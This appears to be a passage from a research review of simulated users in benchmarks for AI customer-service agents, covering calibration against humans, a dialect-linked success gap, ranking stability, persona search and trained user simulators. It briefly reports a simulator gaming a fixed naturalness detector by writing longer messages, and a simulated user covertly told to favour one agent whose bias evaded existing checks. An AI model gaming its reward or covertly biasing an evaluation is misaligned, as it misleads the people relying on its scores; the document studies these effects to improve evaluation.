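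The finding that simulation underestimates agents on hard tasks is partly a product of how the researchers chose those tasks. If GPT-4o solves a task 30% of the time with the simulated customer, it will still fail all five runs about 17% of the time, and the task will then count as having a success rate of zero. If all success rates were equally common among the tasks, GPT-4o would solve those with no successes in five runs about 14% of the time in new runs. The 30.8% should then be compared with 14% rather than zero, which removes almost half of the gap.

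The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks holds up better. By the same reasoning, the assistant would succeed in about 57% of new runs on tasks where it had succeeded three times in five, still far above the 39.0% with people. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task can change the result a lot.

Under the same assumption, even a perfect simulated customer would have an ECE of about 8.6 points in this design. The observed 15.1 still indicates a real mismatch, but a smaller one than the raw figure suggests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* largely avoids the problem by defining a task's difficulty as the agent's average success across all the simulated users. It also compares groups of people with one another and finds a calibration error of about eight points between them, so a simulated user can't be expected to do much better than that.

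### Differences by dialect, age and country

*Lost in Simulation* also compares white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Participants reported their own race and dialect.

| Participants | Approximate number | Agent's success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 40 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
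| Standard American English, 35–54 | 40 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 40 | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 40 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 40 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 22 | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 40 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 40 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 40 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Overall, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English (p < 0.001).

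The claim that the gap grows with age is less well supported. The gap was 8 points among the youngest participants, 12 in the middle group and 19 among the oldest. The dialect effect was significant in each of the two older groups, but the paper doesn't report a test of whether the two effects differ in size. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could easily explain the difference between those two groups, partly because only 22 AAVE speakers were 55 or over. The differences between countries were not significant, and the paper gives no margins of error for the calibration errors.

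Every comparison used the same simulated customer. The average score with that customer, 50%, is close to the result for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points above the result for speakers of AAVE. A company that relied on the simulated score would therefore overestimate how well it serves AAVE speakers.

The study doesn't establish what causes the gap. Both groups wrote messages of similar length and were about equally polite. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English. Since every AAVE speaker in the comparison was Black and every speaker of Standard American English was white, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the groups.

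### Why a ranking can survive wrong scores

Someone choosing between assistants may only need to know how they rank. Suppose assistants A, B and C succeed with 40%, 50% and 60% of people. If a simulated user volunteers information that turns half of each assistant's failures into successes, the scores rise to 70%, 75% and 80%. All three scores are far too high, but the ranking is still correct.

The ranking stays the same because the simulated user helps every assistant in the same way. Suppose instead that A usually fails because it doesn't ask questions, so a talkative user turns three-quarters of its failures into successes. A's score rises to 85%, which moves it from last place to first. A ranking is therefore most reliable when the assistants have similar weaknesses, and becomes least reliable when one of them depends on something the simulated user gets wrong.

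Even if the simulated user preserves the correct order, that order is harder to detect when the scores are closer together. In the first version of the example, the gap between A and B shrinks from ten points with people to five with the simulated user. With 165 tasks run once each, A would come out ahead of B by chance about 3% of the time with people and about 15% of the time with the simulated user.

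### How well simulated users rank assistants

SimulatorArena, a benchmark by Dou and colleagues, tests rankings of assistants on maths tutoring and document writing. People talked with an assistant and rated it from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each person in a new conversation with the same assistant, and a language-model judge rated that conversation on the same scale.

Dou and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. They compared their basic simulated user with versions that also had a profile of the person. For tutoring, the best profile described how the student interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. For writing, the best profile also covered the person's preferences and writing style.

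| What the correlation compares | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, best profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups (assistant and difficulty or document type) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The paper's main result, shown in the middle row, is that profiles clearly help. The improvement is statistically significant but probably somewhat overstated, because Dou and colleagues chose the best of several profiles on the same data they used to measure the improvement.

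The last row, which is the one relevant to a buyer, is less favourable to profiles. In tutoring, the simulated user without a profile already ranked the nine assistants almost perfectly, so adding a profile could improve the ranking only slightly. In writing, the ranking was poor with or without a profile.

The spread of human ratings explains much of this difference. The tutors' average ratings differed clearly, ranging from 5.61 to 8.41. In writing, seven of the nine assistants averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, so the order among them may be mostly noise. The simulated users did identify the two weak writing assistants. The Pearson correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was above 0.9 in writing with or without a profile.

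SimulatorArena also gives a real example of scores changing with simulated users while the ranking stayed the same. In tutoring, people gave average scores of 7.56 to GPT-4o mini, 7.20 to Mistral Large 2 and 6.70 to Llama 3.1 8B. In a later run with simulated students, the averages were 8.56, 8.08 and 6.48, so the gap between first and last grew from 0.86 to 2.08. The two sets of maths problems were not identical, so the simulated students may not account for all of that change.

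The choice of simulated user can also raise the scores of particular assistants. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants respond to people's emotions, ran its tests with two models as the user, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each simulated user scored the assistant running on its own model higher than the other simulated user did. With those two assistants left out, the rankings from the two simulated users correlated at 0.93. They correlated less well with a human ranking, at 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. People ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 several places lower than the simulated users did, and some found Kimi's inner monologues unnatural. Language models can miss the same faults, so agreement between simulated users is weak evidence that people would agree.

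Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulated user to favour one agent by excusing its mistakes and giving it warmer feedback. This shifted the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three existing sets of measures for judging simulated users, including SimulatorArena's, reliably detected the favouritism. In a separate comparison of six simulators, SimulatorArena's simulator produced the ranking closest to one based on real users' reactions, but a different simulator behaved most like real users. Bernard and Balog had also found, on a small scale, that the most lifelike simulator is not necessarily the best one for evaluation.

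Changing the simulated user is most likely to change the ranking of agents when their scores are close. The Rufus-Air tests used Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as simulated customers. In telephone support, the four agents ranked in the same order with all three. Rufus-Air led on the shop tasks with all three, but by only 0.2 points with Sonnet 5. On the airline tasks, Nemotron-3-Super led with Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5, and Rufus-Air led with Sonnet 4.5.

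### Whether simulated users help or hinder agents

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* describes simulated users as an "easy mode" for agents, whereas *Lost in Simulation* finds that they underestimate agents on the hardest tasks. The two studies disagree less than this suggests:

| | *Lost in Simulation* | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
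| Simulated customer | GPT-4o | 31 models |
| Tasks | 18 shop tasks, evenly spread over six levels of difficulty | All 165 shop and airline tasks |
| Success with people | 45.2% (United States) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated customers | 50.0% | Up to 77.8%; above 63.6% with most general-purpose models and below it with all four specialised ones |

In both studies, the agent usually scored higher overall when a general-purpose model played the user than when a person did. The exceptions were the hardest tasks in *Lost in Simulation*, where selection explains part of the gap, and the specialised models, which had trouble following the instructions.

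Two opposing effects can account for this pattern. Simulated users help the agent by volunteering information, writing clearly and staying patient. They hurt it by losing track of part of the goal or inventing facts, which can make a task impossible. A capable general-purpose model makes fewer of these mistakes, so agents tend to score higher with it than with real people, while they tend to score lower with a small specialised model. The same split appeared in 2009, when Schatzmann and Young's hand-written simulator overestimated how well their dialogue policies would do with people and their trained one underestimated it.

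Task difficulty probably also matters. If an agent already solves a task every time, a helpful user can't raise its score, but a user that makes mistakes can lower it. If the agent sometimes fails the task, a detail the user volunteers can help it succeed. No study has yet varied the agent, task difficulty and the simulated user together while also testing every agent with people, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

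A lower score with people also doesn't always mean that the agent performed worse. The researchers behind *Lost in Simulation* read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was at fault:

| Who caused the failure | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

If these samples are typical, the agent alone caused the failure in about 24% of all conversations with the simulated customer and about 13% of those with people, even though its overall score was lower with people. In many of the failures with people, participants had misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them. Some of these would not count as failures outside a test, since a real customer who forgets to mention a second item hasn't broken any instructions. But real customers are also vague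 and misunderstand things, and a good agent should be able to cope with that.

### What a published score should state

Anyone who publishes a score should name the exact model that played the user and give its full prompt, settings and tools. They should also report the version of the tasks, the number of runs per task and how much the results varied. Checking a sample of failures by hand would let readers see how many the simulated user caused.

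Evaluators should test all agents in a comparison with the same simulated user, then repeat the comparison with at least one user model from a different developer. If the leader changes, as it did on the airline tasks in the Rufus-Air tests, they should report a tie or leave the ranking undecided.

Claims about real customers should be checked with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones, then reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. The report should describe the participants, since results with one group may not apply to another.

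The human and simulated conversations must also involve the same agent and the same tasks. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which reuses the human τ-bench conversations, keeps GPT-5.2 as the agent for this reason. It also drops conversations about tasks that the benchmark's designers later removed, which leaves 483 of the 495.

By these standards, anyone reporting that GPT-4o solves 67.8% of τ-bench's shop tasks should also give two other results. Over three runs, it solved between 67% and 76%, depending on which of four models played the customer. On a subset of 18 tasks, its success rate was 50% with a simulated customer and 45% with people in the United States.

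## Making simulated users behave more like people

Researchers have tried to make simulated users more lifelike by changing the instructions for a general-purpose model and by training a model on human-written messages. New instructions are easy to try, but they can make the simulation less realistic. Telling GPT-5-mini to be hesitant and frustrated made it behave less like real τ-bench customers overall, and when Chen allowed simulated parents to lose interest, the ones based on real buyers became too reluctant.

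### Four difficult behaviours

Real customers ask for things a company doesn't offer, wander off the subject, lose patience and send half-finished messages. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim et al., 2025) presents a simulated user for each of these behaviours. Each is still supposed to give the agent all the information it needs, so a good agent can complete the task.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, tried the four users on three agents: GPT-5.4-nano, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They took 50 tasks from MultiWOZ and 50 from each τ-bench domain, and ran each task five times. A language-model judge checked whether the user had conveyed everything required and behaved plausibly. If not, the team discarded the conversation and tried again. These are averages over the three agents:

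| Simulated user | Agent's success, MultiWOZ | Agent's success, shop | Agent's success, airline | Valid at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.8% | 46.9% | 29.5% | 93.3% |
| Emotional | 88.1% | 49.2% | 29.5% | 83.6% |
| Sends fragments | 85.1% | 40.5% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| Goes off on tangents | 87.1% | 42.8% | 32.7% | 75.3% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 55.7% | 42.1% | 26.1% | 84.7% |
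| Found by adversarial search | 75.9% | 29.9% | 24.7% | 94.7% |

Emotional users didn't lower the average in any domain by more than a point. Fragments and tangents lowered the agents' scores by a few points in the shop domain. Requests for unavailable services had by far the largest effect, but only on MultiWOZ. Sharma and colleagues note that the simulated user making these requests often strayed from its goal, but the success rates include only valid conversations, so straying can't explain the drop. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 98% of this user's first attempts were valid, and the chance of four successes in a row still fell from 0.92 to 0.16.

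The last row comes from the team's own method, which has no fixed list of behaviours. For each task, a language model rewrites the simulated user's tactics over 20 trial conversations. The method keeps tactics that make the agent fail more of the task, but heavily penalises those that make the user withhold required information or behave implausibly. Many of the resulting users hold back a fallback or a detail until late in the conversation. Tactics found with two smaller agents had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6-Sol, but tactics from a new search with GPT-5.6-Sol itself cut its chance of four successes in a row from 0.30 to 0.11. These users can show how an agent might fail, but not how often real customers would make it fail, because the search looks for the worst plausible user.

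### Searching for lifelike personas

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses a similar search to make simulated users realistic. The search develops a short program that generates personas. For each task, the program prompts a language model to describe up to ten people who would pursue the same goal in different ways, then expands each description into instructions for the simulated user's prompt. The first version of the program varied terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity.

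In each round, users with the new personas talk to an agent. A program reduces every conversation to 19 numbers, based on the behavioural measures behind the User-Sim Index. The score for the round has two parts. Human-likeness is the probability that a conversation came from a person, according to a classifier trained on real conversations and on ones with the default simulated user. Coverage measures how well the personas for a task span the range of real users:

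coverage = max(0, 1 − (d₁ + d₂) / 2d)

Here d₁ is the average distance from a human conversation to the nearest simulated one, d₂ is the average distance from a simulated conversation to the nearest human one, and d is the average distance between two human conversations. Ten copies of one convincing simulated conversation would have a small d₂ but a large d₁, because most human conversations would be far from it. In each of up to 70 rounds, a language model reads the scores, along with excerpts from the best and worst conversations, and edits the program.

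On the shop tasks, the search raised human-likeness from 0.11 with the default user to 0.78 (people scored 0.95) and coverage from 0.05 to 0.60. Asking a language model for ten personas in a single prompt reached only 0.29 for human-likeness and 0.10 for coverage, so most of the gain came from the search. The search replaced general labels such as "terse" with concrete instructions, such as answering only one question at a time or leaving the order number out of the first message. A search that began with polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users reached similar scores, so the four starting traits mattered little.

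The personas' coverage of 0.60 is almost the same as the 0.61 for people, but the comparison favours the personas. Each task had ten simulated conversations and only three human ones, and a larger set of conversations gets higher coverage.

Simulated users can also score well on the classifier without behaving like people. On tasks from WildChat, the personas scored 0.990 for human-likeness and people scored 0.989, but on the four behavioural dimensions of the User-Sim Index, the personas averaged 49.7 out of 100 and people averaged 81.4. The classifier had learned to recognise only the default simulated user, so a simulated user that differed from people in other ways could still get a high score.

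A blind test gives more independent support. Sixteen people read 87 shop conversations and judged whether each customer was human. They answered yes for 80.4% of the users with personas, 80.0% of the real people and 46.5% of the default users. The sample is small, but the difference between the two kinds of simulated user is too large to attribute to chance.

The team also trained one agent on conversations with the default user and another on a mixture that included the personas, then had 36 people try them in 239 chats. The agent trained with personas succeeded 36.4% of the time, and the other 29.5%. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, which *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports as a 23% relative improvement. If each agent had about half of the chats, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2% with persona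 training, which is somewhat stronger evidence that it helped.

### Profiles of real users

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) takes its personas directly from real people. GPT-4o produced 7,275 profiles from 21,637 selected WildChat conversations by 7,311 people. Each profile turns one person's messages into up to 15 commands, such as to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating or to ask for more options when unsatisfied, with quotations as examples.

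To test the profiles, the team extracted the person's problem from each of 600 conversations. GPT-4o then played that person twice, once with only the problem and once with the profile as well. A GPT-4o judge compared each simulated conversation with the original and decided whether the two users matched on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Match without profile | Match with profile |
|---|---|---|
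| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Way of giving information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pace and order | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge matched nearly every time with or without a profile, which raises both averages. Over the other four dimensions, the match rate rose from 6.9% to 33.3% with a profile. That gain is larger than the gain in the overall average, but two-thirds of the judgments on these dimensions were still mismatches.

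In 530 of the 600 cases, GPT-4o had used the test conversation when writing the person's profile. Zhu and colleagues removed quotations from that conversation but kept the commands. The test therefore shows that a model can partly follow a description of how someone wrote, but it is weaker evidence that the profile would predict how the same person writes in a new conversation.

### Exaggerated moods and forgotten instructions

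The instructions for some τ-bench customers include a mood, and Zhu and colleagues found that models act it out very differently. When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the moods in the instructions and 514 without them.

The team had GPT-4o strip the moods from the tasks, then ran the tasks again with six models as the customer and GPT-4.1 as the agent. Average success rose from 61.4% to 68.4% in the shop but hardly changed at the airline. Zhu and colleagues conclude that hand-written moods add artificial difficulty. However, exaggeration can't be the whole reason, because the largest gain, 16.7 points, came with GPT-4o as the customer, whose tone the moods had barely affected. When it stripped the moods, GPT-4o may also have removed instructions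 that changed what the customer did, such as an instruction to insist on something.

Adding the profiles to the stripped tasks lowered success again, by 3.5 points in the shop and 3.2 at the airline. The evidence is thin for the team's view that realistic communication caused these drops. Across three runs with different profiles, a typical model's score varied by 5.9 points in the shop and 8.0 at the airline. Success rose with profiles for two of the six models in the shop and one at the airline.

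The failed conversations are more informative than the averages. In one airline task, the simulated customer without a profile asked the agent to cancel two specific reservations. With a terse profile, the customer told the agent to go ahead with the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. Real people write like that, and a careful agent would have checked. In another task, the customer was supposed to demand a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. With a hesitant profile, the customer agreed to cancel at the first opportunity. This is goal drift, and the prompt encouraged it by giving the profile the highest priority.

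### Judging human-likeness on its own

*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether simulated users sound human, not whether the task succeeds. It uses 795 real conversations from four public collections. A language model describes each person's goal and manner, and the simulated user acts out that description with an assistant that can see the original conversation and follows it. Three of the measures track how varied the user's words are, and three rely on a language-model judge.

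The two sets of measures often gave different results. The judge rated Claude Sonnet 4 among the most human-like simulated users, but its vocabulary was more varied than people's in one collection and less varied in another. Scores also depended on which model was the judge. When GPT-4o simulated the user, its similarity to the real user ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 across judges, and GPT-4o itself gave the highest score.

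Hathidara and colleagues tried replacing the full description given to the simulated user with a topic of three to eight words. They tested this on ClariQ, a collection of conversations with clarifying questions, where the judge chose which of two users was the real person. The judge picked the simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4, 62% of the time when that user had the full description and 84% when it had only the topic. The simulated user's similarity to the original person fell from 0.21 to 0.19. The team concludes that a user with only a topic sounds more natural but follows the person's specific goal less closely.

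The drop in similarity is too small to say much about drift, and in another collection Claude did not sound more human when given only a topic. The 84% also points to a problem with the judge. An accurate judge would have picked the real person nearly every time, and one that was guessing would have picked the simulated user about half the time. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4, so it may have preferred its own style. Its scores correlated moderately with human ratings in other tests, but sounding human to a language model is clearly different from resembling people.

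### Training on the human side of conversations

Developers usually train a chatbot to predict the assistant's replies in a set of conversations. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8B, to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far and a summary of what the user wanted. They used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make the recorded text more probable.

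The method makes some behaviour more natural without anyone having to describe it. In tests by Gul and colleagues, UserLM-8B passed as human about five times as often as GPT-5.6-Sol. It also avoided prompted simulators' common habit of revealing too much of their goal in the first message. Two of those simulators, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, conveyed 70–77% of their goal there, compared with 56% for people.

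But UserLM-8B often failed to convey its goal. In conversation, 31.2% of its messages conveyed no part of the goal, compared with 6.9% of people's. It conveyed 88% of goals with one part but only 47% of goals with seven. It also used a median of 204 words for each part it conveyed, while people used 34. In one example from Gul and colleagues, it ended the conversation before stating all its requirements. In other conversations it never stopped, and overall it ended only 37.5% of them within the six-message limit.

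These weaknesses complicate a result that Sharma and colleagues cite in favour of realistic users: assistants scored much lower with Naous and colleagues' simulator. Some of that drop may come from realistic behaviour that assistants handle badly, and some from the simulator leaving out part of its goal.

### UserLM-2.0

Gul and colleagues released UserLM-2.0 in October 2026. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the user's side of about 168,000 WildChat conversations, much as for UserLM-8B. They then used reinforcement learning to improve how it pursued its goal, with this reward for each conversation:

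r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the user conveys, according to a language-model judge. Naturalness is 1 if a detector gives the conversation more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise. Termination is 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying everything, −0.2 if the user ends it too soon, and 0 if the user never ends it.

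A simulated user that conveys three of four parts, fools the detector and then says goodbye gets a reward of 1 × (0.75 + 1 − 0.2) = 1.55. If it instead conveyed all four parts but failed to fool the detector, its reward would be 1 × (1 + 0 + 0.2) = 1.2. Copying the instructions into the chat makes the quality score 0, and because quality multiplies everything else, the reward is also 0.

The simulated user sees a vaguer intent than the judge. It might be given only the intent to plan topics for a cybersecurity workshop, while the judge has a numbered list of steps that a person with that intent could take. The simulated user therefore has to work out what such a person would ask for, and its requests can differ each time.

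### A detector that keeps changing

The detector is a small language model of 395 million parameters that reads the user's messages and the vague intent. Its input leaves out the assistant's messages because the chatbots in WildChat write differently from the assistant in the simulation, so the detector could distinguish WildChat conversations from simulated ones perfectly using the assistant's messages alone.

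When Gul and colleagues trained the detector only once, the simulator learned within 75 steps to earn the maximum naturalness reward by writing much longer messages over fewer turns, without making the messages lifelike. The team therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps. Half of the new training examples came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, so that the detector would still catch earlier exploits.

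The naturalness reward made a large difference to the final simulator. The table gives percentages for versions trained with different rewards:

| Source of the naturalness reward | Coverage | Passes as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 76.0 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| No naturalness reward | 90.4 | 42.0 | 20.7 |
| Detector trained once | 88.7 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Language-model judge, marks out of 5 | 91.6 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
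| Language-model judge, choosing between two | 92.8 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| Detector retrained every 25 steps | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |

Simulated users trained with a naturalness reward from either of the two judges or the fixed detector passed as human less often than those trained without a naturalness reward. This is a reason to be cautious about the persona search too, because its classifier also stayed fixed throughout, although its coverage score was meant to limit the harm this could do.

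The last column shows the main result. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 46.2% of the test set, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, SFTUser-14B, 13.0% for UserLM-8B and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol failed mostly on naturalness, where its pass rate was 10.2%, even though its prompt mentioned that users make typos and told it to spread information over several turns.

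Reinforcement learning accounts for a little over half of the gain over SFTUser-14B, as the first stage of training had already reached 27.8%. Longer goals remain hard for every simulator. With seven parts to convey, UserLM-2.0's valid share fell to 12.6%, but no earlier simulator exceeded 1%.

### What "valid" means

A conversation counts as valid if it passes the quality check, the user ends it and conveys at least 80% of the goal, and at least one of three detectors scores it at least 50% human. One detector was trained to recognise the particular simulator under test, another was trained on all the simulators together, and the third is Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

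Needing to fool only one of the three makes the test lenient, and it hides a change during training. These are the average scores that the detectors gave, where 100 means certainly human:

| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | UserLM-2.0 | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on this simulator | 25.3 | 9.4 | 96.4 |
| Trained on all simulators | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
| Pangram | 50.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |

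Reinforcement learning made the simulator more convincing to Pangram but less convincing to both detectors trained on WildChat. The overall pass rate still rose slightly, from 68.2% to 71.8%. UserLM-2.0 averaged 9.4 with the strictest detector, so at most about 19% of its conversations can have scored 50 or more. If a valid conversation had to fool all three detectors, UserLM-2.0's result would drop from 46.2% to at most about 19%, and the version from before reinforcement learning might do better. UserLM-2.0 would still lead the prompted models, because GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 0.3 with its own detector.

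None of the four conditions checks whether the user invented something, so a simulated user could convey its whole goal, add three requirements of its own, and still produce a valid conversation. Adding requirements is acceptable for a vague intent, where the user is supposed to fill in the details, but not for a τ-bench task.

The human data used as the standard is also narrow. Gul and colleagues trained and tested UserLM-2.0 on different people from the same log, WildChat, and used only English conversations. A simulator that fits this log well may still imitate someone calling a phone company poorly. WildChat's users are also unrepresentative of customers in general. In the part that Zhu and colleagues used, 72% of the people whose age they could determine or infer were under 35. The automatic judges rated only 80.2% of the real conversations as valid, partly because the judges make mistakes.

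### Cost, control and human data

The methods need very different amounts of human conversation:

| Method | Human conversations used | What the method changes | Tested on customer-service tasks with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four difficult behaviours | None needed | Prompt | Yes |
| Persona search | 495 for shop and airline tasks | Prompt, after up to 70 rounds of search | Yes |
| RealUserSim | 21,637 | Prompt, with one profile per person | Yes |
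| UserLM-2.0 | About 190,000 | Model weights | No |

Once trained, a small simulator is much cheaper to run. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205.20 with GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol's figure is inflated because most of its conversations don't count as valid. If invalid conversations are included, 100 conversations cost about $0.05 with UserLM-2.0 and $14 with GPT-5.6-Sol, which is still about 270 times as much. These estimates leave out the cost of training UserLM-2.0. The persona search has no training cost, but every round requires many conversations with an agent, and the adversarial search has to start again for each task and each agent.

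Prompted simulators are easier to control than trained ones. A designer can add a persona to an existing τ-bench task without changing the order number, the fallback or the correct final state. The persona may still override the goal, as it did with the hesitant airline customer, so someone has to check the conversations. UserLM-2.0 learned to expand a vague intent in chats without tools, and its training didn't reward it for waiting until the agent asks before giving an exact order number. Gul and colleagues leave simulating users who work with files and tools to future research, and note that suitable training conversations are scarce.

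A shortage of suitable conversations also limits the persona search, because its classifier and coverage score both need examples of real people doing the same kind of task. For customer service, it could reuse the 495 human τ-bench conversations. A company with its own chat records would have more, but a model trained on them could repeat customers' private information, a risk Gul and colleagues raise.

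One possible compromise is to let a prompted model or a stack decide what the user says next, and a trained simulator decide how to say it. The trained model would receive only the facts for that message, so it would have less of the goal to lose track of. Shi and colleagues' agenda simulator with retrieved sentences was a simple version of this, and it trained one of their two best systems.
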